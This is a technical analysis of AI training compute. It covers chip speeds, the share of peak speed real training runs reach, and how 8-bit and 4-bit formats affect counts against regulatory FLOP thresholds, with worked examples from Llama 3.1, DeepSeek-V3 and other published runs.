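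Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, because servers, networks and cooling also use power. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* gives about 1.7 kW per B200 with everything included, against 1 kW for the chip alone. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW each. Rubin is 78% faster than the B200 at 16-bit precision, and it uses 47% more power if the 1.7 kW and 2.5 kW figures cover the same equipment.

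These differences in speed are a problem for a rule that counts chips. Suppose a government had required a licence for more than 16 top-end chips when the H100 was new. Today, someone could own 16 Rubin GPUs without a licence and have the 16-bit speed of 65 H100s, or the 8-bit speed of 141. An owner of 17 V100s would need a licence, even though those chips together are about as fast as two H100s. Japan's planned national AI facility, with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, would have far fewer chips than a 100,000-chip H100 cluster but would be faster even in 16-bit.

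Writing the rule in H100-equivalents or FLOP/s solves most of this problem, provided the rule also names the number format. Epoch AI mentions an alternative measure, which multiplies a chip's speed by the width of the numbers in bits. This used to make the choice of format unimportant. The H100 scores about 15,800 in either 16-bit or 8-bit, but Rubin scores 64,000 in 16-bit and 140,000 in 8-bit. A limit on a site's electrical power would go out of date more slowly than a limit on chips, though it would still allow more computing power with every generation.

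### Which chips make up the supply in 2026

Most new AI computing capacity in 2026 comes from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and most of that probably comes from the B300 in GB300 racks. Epoch AI estimates that the B300 made up two-thirds of Blackwell sales by the quarter that ended in October 2025. In January 2026, the B300 accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 for less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

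Rubin arrived too late to change the year's total much. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. In November Nvidia announced that Rubin racks had shipped, and Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, called the launch the fastest in the company's history. The large cloud companies took about a month to bring the racks into production, half as long as they took with the first Blackwell racks. Rubin will presumably dominate in 2027, when Nvidia plans to follow it with Rubin Ultra.

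Google's TPUs come second. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is 2.5 H100s per chip, slightly more than the TPU v7's 2.3, so the shipments must already include newer models. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had begun shipping one of them, the TPU 8i, whose performance Broadcom's chief executive compares to Rubin's.

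Nvidia's data centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October gives a rough estimate of its chip sales over a similar period. If four-fifths of that revenue came from computing hardware, as in recent years, and all of that hardware was GB300s at about $43,500 each, Nvidia sold 2 million chips, equivalent to 5 million H100s in 8-bit. The true number depends on prices and on how many of the chips were Rubins, but the ratio agrees with the share of over 60% of all AI computing power that *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reported for Nvidia in January.

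Amazon supplies much of the remainder, while Meta and Microsoft make far fewer chips. Epoch AI cut its estimate for the Trainium2 from 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed volumes (*Changelog*, 2026), which suggests how uncertain these counts are for companies that mostly use their own chips.

Many of the chips in data centres are older than the ones on sale. By October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s outside China, compared with 3 million of the newer Blackwells, and Epoch AI assumes that a chip lasts three to six years. An inspector in 2026 will therefore still find many H100s, often at companies that also have chips several times faster.

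## What share of peak speed do real training runs reach?

Large runs of dense models have reached about 38% to 55% of their chips' 16-bit peak speed while training was under way. Two recent mixture-of-experts runs reached about 21%. The share over a whole run is lower because the chips sit idle after failures.

Google researchers introduced model FLOP utilization in 2022, in their paper on the language model PaLM. In the form that *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives, it compares the tokens a system processes per second with the number it would process at peak speed:

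utilization = actual tokens per second ÷ tokens per second at peak

tokens per second at peak = peak speed ÷ (6 × parameters + 12 × layers × width × text length)

The first term in the brackets is the parameter rule and the second is attention. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. On texts of 8,192 tokens, each token takes 2.43×10^12 FLOP for the parameters and 0.20×10^12 for attention, so one H100 at peak speed would process 376 tokens per second. If it actually processes 150, its utilization is 40%.

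Some developers leave attention out when they count operations. The AI company Reflection does so in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), where attention made up only about 2% of the operations in pre-training. For Llama on texts of 8,192 tokens, leaving attention out would lower the calculated share of peak speed from 40% to 37%.

### Busy chips and useful work

Hardware FLOP utilization counts every operation the chips carry out, including repeated ones. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but these often don't fit in memory, so the software discards them and calculates them again. Recomputing all of them adds a second forward pass, which raises the count from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token and makes hardware utilization a third higher than model utilization.

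Utilization figures that count recomputed operations are easy to confuse with those that don't. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at Nvidia that trained an image and video model on 256 GB200s. The training software reported 26% utilization, while counters built into the chips showed 34%. The software had left out the recomputed operations, and adding them raised its figure to 33%. The original 26% was correct by the PaLM definition, although Pedersen and colleagues treat it as a mistake. It is also the figure to use for the EU's threshold, since the Commission exempts calculations repeated to save memory.

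Neither measure normally covers time when training has stopped, so developers separately report the share of elapsed time spent on useful training. Meta calls this effective training time, and Reflection calls it goodput. Reflection counts a step only if its result survives into the final model.

If "90 days" in the chip formula means calendar days, utilization has to be the share of peak speed reached while training multiplied by the share of time spent training. The standard case of 40% could therefore mean 44% of peak speed while training, with the cluster doing useful work 90% of the time.

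### Where the speed goes

**Memory traffic.** A chip can only calculate with numbers that have arrived from its memory. Matrix multiplication uses each number many times, but the steps in between, such as rescaling a layer's output, do little arithmetic on each number and spend most of their time moving data. Matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the operations in a transformer layer, according to a study that Pedersen and colleagues cite, but the remaining 0.2% takes much more than 0.2% of the time. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) reports that the forward pass through a layer became 6% faster when eight A100s shared some of these small steps instead of each doing them in full.

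**Communication.** The largest models don't fit on one chip, so several chips each hold a part and exchange results. Groups of chips also work on different texts and combine their corrections to the parameters after every step. When Korthikanti and colleagues went from 280 A100s to 2,240 by adding such groups, utilization fell from 56.0% to 54.2%. Good software sends data while the chip is calculating, but obscure problems can interfere. In Reflection's run, one small program occupied so many of the chip's processors that it delayed transfers, and replacing it shortened each step by 10%. At Nvidia, a team raised utilization 2.5-fold in a run on 256 H100s by removing a debugging option that had been left on.

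**Idle pipeline stages.** Developers often divide a model's layers into stages on different chips, like an assembly line. The last stage has nothing to do until the first pieces of a batch arrive, and the first stage runs out of work before the others. For the schedule Meta used, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the ratio of idle to working time as

(stages − 1) ÷ (blocks of layers per chip × pieces per batch)

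With 16 stages, 16 pieces and one block per chip, the chips' idle time would be 94% of their working time. Giving each chip eight smaller blocks from different parts of the model cuts that to 12%. A larger batch with more pieces also reduces idle time, but developers can't increase the batch indefinitely without affecting how well the model learns.

Korthikanti and colleagues found that recomputing everything adds 30–40% to the running time. They avoided most of this by recomputing only the parts of attention that use a lot of memory but little arithmetic, and by spreading other stored results across the chips. On a model with 530 billion parameters, utilization rose from 42.1% to 54.2%. The chips were probably no busier than before, because hardware utilization with full recomputation would already have been about 56%.

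Under heavy load, an H100 slows down to stay within its power and temperature limits. Its peak of 989 TFLOPS assumes that its Tensor Cores run at 1,830 MHz, but Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of only 1,352 MHz when they ran large 16-bit multiplications back to back. That is 74% of the assumed clock speed, so under this load the chip could not exceed 74% of its peak even if it were never idle. At that speed, the theoretical minimum for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would rise from 13,000 H100s to about 17,600. This isn't a hard limit, because training has pauses that let the clock recover somewhat. Meta also saw speed vary by 1–2% over the day because of heat, with a dip around noon.

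The chips wait for each other at every step, so a single slow one can delay thousands. Reflection grades its machines and trains on only the best 16 of the 18 in each rack. The other two are spares that do less important work until they are needed. Its 6,144 training GPUs would occupy 96 racks, which would hold 6,912 GPUs including the spares.

**Failures and restarts.** When a chip fails, the whole job usually stops and goes back to the last saved copy of the model. Reflection's pre-training run had 103 recoveries in 21.9 days. Each typically took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step and at least another half hour to regain most of the earlier speed, so each restart disrupted training for roughly an hour. Nineteen times, the run crashed again before returning to full speed.

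The time lost this way varies widely. ByteDance kept 9,600 GPUs on useful training for 97% of the time over three months, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) mentions a run that should have lasted about 25 days at its measured utilization but took about 57.

### Llama 3.1 405B, worked through

Few developers have published as much about a large run as Meta did about Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. It is old by now, but at 3.8×10^25 FLOP it is well above the EU's threshold, and the figures are complete enough to check against each other. Meta reported these speeds:

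| H100s | Text length (tokens) | TFLOPS per chip | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 430 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 8,192 | 400 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 131,072 | 380 | 38% |

The share fell from 43% to 41% because Meta doubled the number of chips without enlarging the batch. Each group of chips got 16 texts per step instead of 32, so there were fewer pieces to keep the pipeline full. The long texts in the last row needed more communication between chips because Meta had to split each one across several of them.

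During 54 days of pre-training, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. That is one unexpected stop per 50,000 chip-hours, a rate at which a single H100 would run for nearly six years between stops. GPUs and their memory caused more than half of the unexpected stops, and software bugs and network faults caused many of the others. Automated systems dealt with all but three without much human help, and Meta reports an effective training time above 90%. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a figure from Meta of one failure every 7.9 hours for smaller jobs, on 1,024 GPUs.

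Meta's model card, which NVIDIA reproduces, makes it possible to calculate utilization for the run as a whole. It gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model:

3.8×10^25 FLOP ÷ (30.84×10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989×10^12 FLOP/s) = 34.6%

The card also gives a total of 39.3 million hours, but this includes two smaller models. Anyone who divides by it gets 27%.

The result of 34.6% is lower than any of the three figures Meta reported, and lost time explains most of the difference. If the chips reached 41% while training and trained for 90% of the time, the average would be 37%. The rest of the difference may come from how the FLOP were counted, since the Joint Research Centre's detailed count of 4.06×10^25 FLOP also gives a utilization of 37% over the whole run. Utilization would be slightly higher if the published hours include some fine-tuning, which is unclear from the model card.

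At 34.6% of peak speed, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 81 million H100-hours, or 37,600 H100s running for 90 days. That is 16% more than in the standard case.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Software for the H100 has improved a lot since Meta's run. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, trained a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on 128 H100s with successive versions of Nvidia's software. Utilization rose from 34% with the version of January 2024 to 54% with that of December 2024, on the same chips. They also tested Llama 3.1 405B on 576 to 2,304 H100s and got about 54% at every size, compared with Meta's 41% on 16,384. (Against the 8-bit peak, 8-bit training of the same model reached 43%.)

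These benchmarks show what a well-tuned system can do for a short time. Patel and Nishball used Nvidia's test scripts on Nvidia's own cluster, and Nvidia's instructions for one such test show a sample run of 50 training steps that takes less than 16 minutes. Few failures are likely in that time, so the 54% must be reduced for failures and restarts before it is used in a 90-day calculation. The speed is still believable for a large cluster, since ByteDance reported 55.2% with a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 older GPUs.

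Ordinary jobs do much worse. Pedersen and colleagues studied 608 training jobs that 26 users in an Nvidia research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. The jobs used between 8 and 5,888 chips, and their average utilization was 25%. Nvidia's review team considers 35–50% healthy. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35%, those on 768 chips averaged 17%, and the nine largest averaged 14%. Many of these jobs were presumably experiments that nobody had tuned. A developer about to occupy 30,000 chips for three months has far more reason to tune its run, so 25% is a poor guess for a typical frontier run, though a reasonable one for a careless or hurried developer.

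The same study casts doubt on utilization figures that developers calculate themselves. One mixture-of-experts job on 288 H100s reported 54%, which would have been among the highest on Nvidia's systems, but the chips' counters measured 26%. The model compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the software counted the experts' work as if they received all 2,048. With the right count, utilization was 18%. Using 54% in the Commission's hardware formula would have overstated the model's training compute threefold.

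Counters in the chips could help a regulator catch errors of this kind. To estimate the share of peak speed a chip reaches, Pedersen and colleagues propose multiplying the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are active by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed. This requires no knowledge of the model. In controlled tests on single multiplications, the results were mostly within a few percentage points of the true value. However, the method counts recomputed operations, so it tends to overstate the total that matters under EU rules.

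For Blackwell chips, long runs are a recent development. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, partly because the copper connections inside them kept failing. Reflection has since trained Beam on 6,144 GB300s. Its utilization compares with the others as follows:

| Run or test | Model type | Chips | Utilization while training |
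|---|---|---|---|
| Korthikanti and colleagues, 530B | dense | 2,240 A100 | 54% |
| ByteDance, 175B | dense | 12,288 older GPUs | 55% |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | dense | up to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% |
| Patel and Nishball, Llama 3.1 405B | dense | up to 2,304 H100 | 54% |
| Nvidia research jobs (average of 608) | various | 8 to 5,888 H100 | 25% |
| EngGPT2 | mixture of experts | up to 512 A100 | 21% |
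| Reflection, Beam | mixture of experts | 6,144 GB300 | 21% |

### Mixture-of-experts models

Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token. The chips have to store and update all 501 billion, but they do only as much useful arithmetic as a much smaller model would need. The matrices are also smaller, and chips handle small matrices less efficiently. The experts sit on different chips, so there is more communication, because every layer has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. Network quality seems to matter more as a result. Patel and Nishball report that Google's older H100 cloud machines were 10% below the average utilization for a dense model, but 15–20% below it for a mixture-of-experts model.

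Beam's 21% applies to steady operation in 16-bit pre-training. Including the slow periods after restarts, the average was 18%. Goodput was 77%, partly because Reflection used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 14% for the whole 21.9 days. The parameter rule gives a similar result. It puts pre-training on 23.8 trillion tokens at about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or 13% of what the chips could have done at peak speed. Reflection uses a peak of 2,250 TFLOPS per chip. With the 2,500 usually given for the GB300, the 13% would fall below 12%.

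Each of Reflection's GB300s averaged about 290 TFLOPS of useful work over the whole period. Meta's H100s reached about 340, with less than half the peak speed. Beam needs far fewer operations per token than Llama, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Reflection wasted its money. But a chip count can be far too low if it assumes that newer chips reach the same share of a higher peak. Some of the loss was avoidable, since goodput rose from 73% to 92% for the last fifth of the run after Reflection fixed several problems.

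Utilization fell further in the later stages of training, as texts got longer. Beam reached 13.7% on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000, though these figures understate utilization because they leave out attention. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report a similar decline for EngGPT2, from 21% in pre-training to 14% with long texts and 8% in the next stage.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model first writes attempts at a task, and most of the chips spend their time on this step. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory but does only two operations with each. Working on many attempts at once lets one read serve all of them, but the attempts differ in length, and some have to wait while a program runs or a test finishes. Ciarfaglia and colleagues give similar reasons for a utilization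 "well below 10%" in post-training, and their totals work out to 8%.

Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks of reinforcement learning, with 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs generating attempts for every GPU that trained the model. So at most about a fifth of the chips were training the model in the usual sense. The reinforcement learning took about 7 million chip-hours, compared with 3.2 million for pre-training.

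An outsider who knew only these chip counts and durations could easily misjudge Beam's position under the EU's AI Act. At 40% utilization, pre-training and reinforcement learning together would come to 3.3×10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold. But pre-training really took 3.3×10^24. Reflection's published utilization figures don't cover reinforcement learning; if it ran at 8%, like EngGPT2's post-training, it would add 4.6×10^24 and leave the sum at about 8×10^24, just below the threshold. At 12% the sum would reach 10^25. (This assumes that the operations used to write the attempts count, as the Commission's general rule suggests, and it ignores the shorter stages in between.)

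### Low, central and high values

The values below are averages over the whole run, including time lost to failures, and refer to 16-bit peak speed.

| | Utilization | H100s for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 52,000 | 112 million |
| Central | 40% | 32,500 | 70 million |
| High | 50% | 26,000 | 56 million |

The high value assumes that chips reach 54% of peak speed, as in the best H100 benchmarks, and that training runs a little over 90% of the time, as Meta and ByteDance have shown is possible. Sustaining this for 90 days on 26,000 chips would be hard, because larger clusters fail more often and communicate over longer distances.

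The central value is somewhat higher than the 35–37% Meta reached in 2024, which seems fair given how much the software has improved since. It suits a dense model trained by a competent developer. For a mixture-of-experts model trained in 16-bit, the low value of 25% is probably a better guess, although leading laboratories may well do better than the companies that publish their figures. Runs can also fall below 25%. Reflection achieved 13% over its whole pre-training run, and at that rate 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s.

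The right value depends on the purpose. An inspector trying to rule out that a site reached 10^26 FLOP should assume at least 50%, because with a lower value they would clear sites where a skilled developer could have reached that total. Someone estimating how much compute a known model took should start from 40% for dense pre-training and lower that to 25% or less for mixture-of-experts models. Reinforcement learning needs a separate, much lower figure.

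## How do 8-bit and 4-bit number formats change the count?

A training run takes the same number of operations in a narrower number format, but it needs fewer chips to finish in a given time because each chip works faster. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic at twice its 16-bit speed, and Blackwell chips do 4-bit arithmetic at four to six times their 16-bit speed. In practice, the saving is smaller than these ratios suggest. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit cuts the number of H100s by roughly 40%, not by half.

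### What a narrow format gives up

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a few bits (the exponent) set the rough size, and the remaining bits (the fraction) set the exact value. With fewer bits, the range shrinks and the gaps between neighbouring values grow:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
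| 16-bit (BF16) | 8 | 7 | about 3×10^38 | 0.4% |
| 8-bit (the E4M3 type) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 6% |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 20% |

These errors apply to numbers in the format's normal range, and very small numbers have larger relative errors. The 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign.

Many numbers inside a model are far smaller than 0.5 and would round to zero, so the software divides each group of numbers by a shared scaling factor before rounding and multiplies by the same factor afterwards. Suppose the largest number in a group is 0.012. Dividing by a factor of 0.002 turns it into 6. Another number in the group, 0.0042, becomes 2.1, which rounds to 2 and so stands for 0.004. But if the group also contains an outlier of 0.12, the factor has to be 0.02, and 0.0042 then becomes 0.21, which rounds to zero.

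When groups are small, an outlier reduces the precision of fewer numbers. DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model in 8-bit with a separate factor for every 128 activations (the numbers that pass between layers) and for every block of 128 by 128 parameters. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses groups of only 16 numbers, each with an 8-bit factor, plus one 32-bit factor for the whole matrix. The group factors raise storage from 4 to 4.5 bits per number. Another 4-bit format, MXFP4, uses groups of 32 and allows only powers of two as factors. In a test on a model with 8 billion parameters, NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) found that MXFP4 needed 36% more training tokens than NVFP4 to reach the same loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token.

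Rounding errors also build up when the chip adds products together. DeepSeek found that in 8-bit mode its H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of each running sum, which led to errors of up to nearly 2% in sums of 4,096 products. So its software moved the partial sums to the chip's general-purpose units after every 128 products and added them there in 32 bits.

Developers keep the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In DeepSeek-V3, these parts were attention, the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, the steps that rescale a layer's output, and the part that chooses experts for each token. DeepSeek also kept a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, because a single training step often changes a parameter by too little to register in a narrow format.

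Training in 4-bit needs further precautions. NVIDIA found that training broke down when every linear layer (layers that consist of large matrix multiplications) was in 4-bit, and recommends leaving about 15% of them, mostly near the end of the model, in a wider format. Its software rounds the corrections that flow backwards through the model up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. For example, 2.2 becomes 2 four times out of five and 3 otherwise, so the errors average out. Before one of the multiplications in the backward pass, the software also multiplies each group of 16 numbers in both inputs by a fixed matrix. This spreads any outlier over its whole group, and the two changes cancel out in the product.

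### Why the whole run gains less than the chip

Only the matrix multiplications in the narrow format get faster. If they take up a share f of the running time in 16-bit, and the new format makes them s times as fast, the gain for the whole run is

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

If f is 75%, doubling the speed of the multiplications makes the run 1.6 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes the run 2.3 times as fast. Even infinitely fast multiplications would make it only four times as fast.

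The 75% figure is realistic for a large dense model on H100s. In Patel and Nishball's benchmarks, Llama 3.1 405B reached 54% of the 16-bit peak and 43% of the 8-bit peak. Since the 8-bit peak is twice as high, the 8-bit run was 1.6 times as fast. Even the multiplications alone don't quite double in speed. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) assumes a factor of 1.8, taken from Nvidia's own software measurements.

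In 4-bit training, the layers left in 16-bit further limit the speed-up. If 15% of the multiplications stay in 16-bit and the others run four times as fast, training is at most 2.8 times as fast as in 16-bit, even if the chips spend all their time multiplying. Measured gains can be much lower. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a model with 4 billion parameters, reports that NVFP4 made training only about 20% faster than 16-bit. A fourfold speed-up of less than a quarter of the running time would give the same gain. Small models have small matrices, so a frontier developer would probably do better, but the peak speed-up is clearly a poor guide to the actual gain.

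Narrow formats can save some time outside the multiplications too. DeepSeek sent activations to the experts in 8-bit, which halved that part of the traffic between chips.

### DeepSeek-V3, worked through

DeepSeek-V3, now two years old, is still the clearest public example of a large 8-bit training run because its developer published the model's dimensions and the chip-hours. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no earlier open-source large model had used 8-bit training. DeepSeek first tested the method on two smaller models, with 16 and 230 billion parameters, training each on about a trillion tokens. Their loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in 16-bit training.

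DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. That is about 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips.

- 6 × 37×10^9 parameters × 14.8×10^12 tokens = 3.3×10^24 FLOP
- 2.664×10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989×10^12 FLOP/s = 9.5×10^24 FLOP at 16-bit peak speed
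- 3.3×10^24 ÷ 9.5×10^24 = 35% of the 16-bit peak, or 17% of the 8-bit peak

The true shares are slightly higher, because the parameter rule leaves out attention and an extra module that predicts a second token ahead. The later training stages added less than 5% to the chip-hours, so the compute for the whole run was about a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

Both percentages are correct, and the European Commission's hardware formula gives the same total with either, as long as each is multiplied by the peak speed for its own format. Combining 35% with the 8-bit peak would double the total. An outsider who knew the run was in 8-bit and assumed the usual 40% utilization would get 7.6×10^24 FLOP, 2.3 times the true figure.

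DeepSeek's H800s each averaged about 340 TFLOPS of useful work, or 17% of peak. Meta's H100s averaged the same when training the dense Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit. A mixture-of-experts model normally runs less efficiently than a dense one, and 8-bit arithmetic presumably made up the difference. The H800's slower links between chips also reduced efficiency. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processors to handle communication, which alone made 15% of the peak unavailable.

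### How far 4-bit training has come

In 2025, Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and an identical model in 8-bit. By the parameter rule, each took about 7×10^23 FLOP. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% above the 8-bit model's for most of the run. The gap widened to just over 1.5% near the end, when the developers reduced the size of the training steps, as is usual. Both models scored 62.6% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The 4-bit model was slightly better at mathematics and almost three points worse at coding, though Nvidia suspects the coding gap was noise. The experiment tested accuracy, and Nvidia did not report how much time the 4-bit format saved.

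Switching back to 16-bit for the last part of training reduces the gap in loss. *Dory1.0-4B* trained in 4-bit for 4.5 trillion tokens, then switched to 16-bit when the training steps began to shrink.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best parts of several 4-bit methods. After a trillion tokens, the loss was 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training for a dense model with 8 billion parameters, and 0.8% higher for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. Its results also show that short tests can be misleading. With every layer in 4-bit, the dense model trained normally for 300 billion tokens and then broke down, and the ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

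Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest published 4-bit run, which pre-trained a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters (55 billion active) on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. The parameter rule gives 6.6×10^24 FLOP, twice as much as for DeepSeek-V3 and nine times as much as for the 2025 experiment. Nvidia believes no one had shown stable and accurate NVFP4 training at this scale before.

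To measure how much 4-bit training reduced accuracy, NVIDIA copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens in 16-bit. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the copies. This test probably understates the gap, because the copies had done nearly all their training in 4-bit and there was no full 16-bit run to compare with. Training also became unstable late in the run, but so did the 16-bit copy, so the 4-bit format probably wasn't the cause.

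None of these runs reaches 10^25 FLOP, so any claim that 4-bit training works at 10^26 FLOP is an extrapolation. Epoch AI believes the major laboratories already train in 8-bit, but the laboratories don't publish the details.

### 100,000 H100s for 100 days

A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days shows how much the format matters at the frontier. At 16-bit peak speed, it could do 8.5×10^26 FLOP in that time, and twice as much at 8-bit peak speed. What it really does depends on the share of peak it reaches:

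| Format and assumption | Share of that format's peak | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, standard utilization | 40% | 3.4×10^26 |
| 8-bit, optimistic | 35% | 6.0×10^26 |
| 8-bit, with the speed-up of 1.6 from the Llama benchmarks | 32% | 5.5×10^26 |
| 8-bit, with DeepSeek-V3's share of peak | 17.3% | 3.0×10^26 |

At 35%, the 8-bit run is 1.75 times as fast as the 16-bit one. That is close to the 1.8 times that Kim and colleagues assume for the multiplications alone, so everything else in training can take up very little time. A figure of 35% is reasonable for an excellent team with a dense model. The last row is lower than the first, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and would have had low utilization in 16-bit as well, so the difference doesn't mean that 8-bit slows training down.

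The cluster would pass 10^26 FLOP after 29 days in 16-bit, or after 17 days in 8-bit at 35%.

The choice of format matters more on Nvidia's newest chips, since Rubin's 8-bit speed is over four times its 16-bit speed. In 16-bit at 40% utilization, 100,000 Rubins would do 1.4×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. If multiplications took up three-quarters of that time, as on the H100, making them 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit would speed up the whole run by a factor of 2.4. The chips would then do 3.3×10^27 FLOP, or 22% of their 8-bit peak. Assuming 35% utilization instead would give 5.3×10^27, which is almost certainly too high. Rubin's memory and links are different from the H100's, so the 3.3×10^27 estimate will remain rough until someone publishes a large run.

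### Does an 8-bit operation teach a model as much as a 16-bit one?

Early research suggested that 16-bit training wastes effort. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They found that low precision has much the same effect as removing parameters:

effective parameters = parameters × (1 − e^(−bits/γ))^3

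Here γ is a constant they fitted to the results. The cube is there because the parameters, the activations and attention each lose some accuracy. Assuming an operation's cost is proportional to its number of bits, they calculated that 7 to 8 bits gives the lowest loss for any budget. Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to make up for the lost accuracy.

Later results cast doubt on these exact numbers. Kumar and colleagues fitted the formula to integer formats and rounded numbers only in the forward pass. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula fits narrow floating-point formats poorly, and *QuEST* (2025) moved the best precision to about 4 bits with a better training method.

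Kim and colleagues have the most useful results for comparing operations, because they rounded numbers in both the forward and backward passes and used the formats that current chips support. They trained 375 models with up to 910 million parameters. In their formula, a narrow format has two main effects. It reduces the effective number of parameters to about 98% of the actual number in 8-bit and 92% in 4-bit, and it adds a small error that further training does not remove. This error arises partly because a parameter can keep flipping between two neighbouring values when the best value lies between them.

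With their fitted values, the formula predicts that an 8-bit run of a model with 910 million parameters and 30 billion training tokens ends with the same loss as a 16-bit run that uses about 96% as much compute. For the better 4-bit methods, the figure is about 77%. Both figures assume that the 16-bit run reduces parameters and tokens by the same proportion. At this size, an H100 that trains 1.6 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit therefore does the equivalent of about 1.5 times as much 16-bit training per hour.

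Narrow formats should become less attractive as runs grow, because the lasting error they cause stays the same while other errors shrink. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as 16-bit in practice, developers should switch entirely to 8-bit at around 5×10^22 FLOP. Nvidia used 4-bit for a run more than a hundred times larger. The fitted values also imply that 4-bit loss always stays at least 0.9% above 16-bit loss, whereas Nvidia measured a gap of less than 0.4% for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia kept many layers in wider formats and had no full 16-bit run for comparison, which could explain some of the difference. The formula also may not hold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, because Kim and colleagues fitted it to runs of less than 2×10^20 FLOP.

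Loss may also understate the harm from 4-bit training. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained very small models on biographies of invented people, each of which appeared between 1 and 256 times. In 4-bit, the models needed 1.3 times as many repetitions to learn the same facts, although their loss was only 0.5% higher. When the biographies were scattered through ordinary web text, the models needed 1.5 times as many repetitions, and their loss was 2% higher. Rare facts contribute little to the average loss that developers watch, so a model can fall behind on them without raising it much. Lu and Zhang put every layer inside the model's main blocks in 4-bit. A version of Nvidia's more careful method removed 60% of the gap in loss, but only 42% of the extra repetitions.

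### How laws treat number formats

The European Commission and the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois all count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer who trains in 8-bit reaches their thresholds with fewer chips or in less time.

US export controls instead rate an AI chip by its "total processing performance", which is its speed multiplied by the number format's width in bits. Epoch AI mentions this product as an alternative measure. The controls use the highest result for any format. This suits a rule about chips because a manufacturer can't inflate or hide a chip's power by quoting its speed in a different format.

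The same weighting would work badly for training compute. It would count an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter, although they are worth about 96% and 77%, judging by the results of Kim and colleagues, at least for small models. The 8-bit run on 100,000 H100s would count as 3.0×10^26 FLOP, less than the 3.4×10^26 of the 16-bit run on the same cluster, even though it would almost certainly produce the better model. A developer close to a threshold could get below it by switching to a narrower format. Counting all operations equally overstates an 8-bit run by only about 4% on the same evidence, far less than the 30% error the Commission accepts in developers' estimates.

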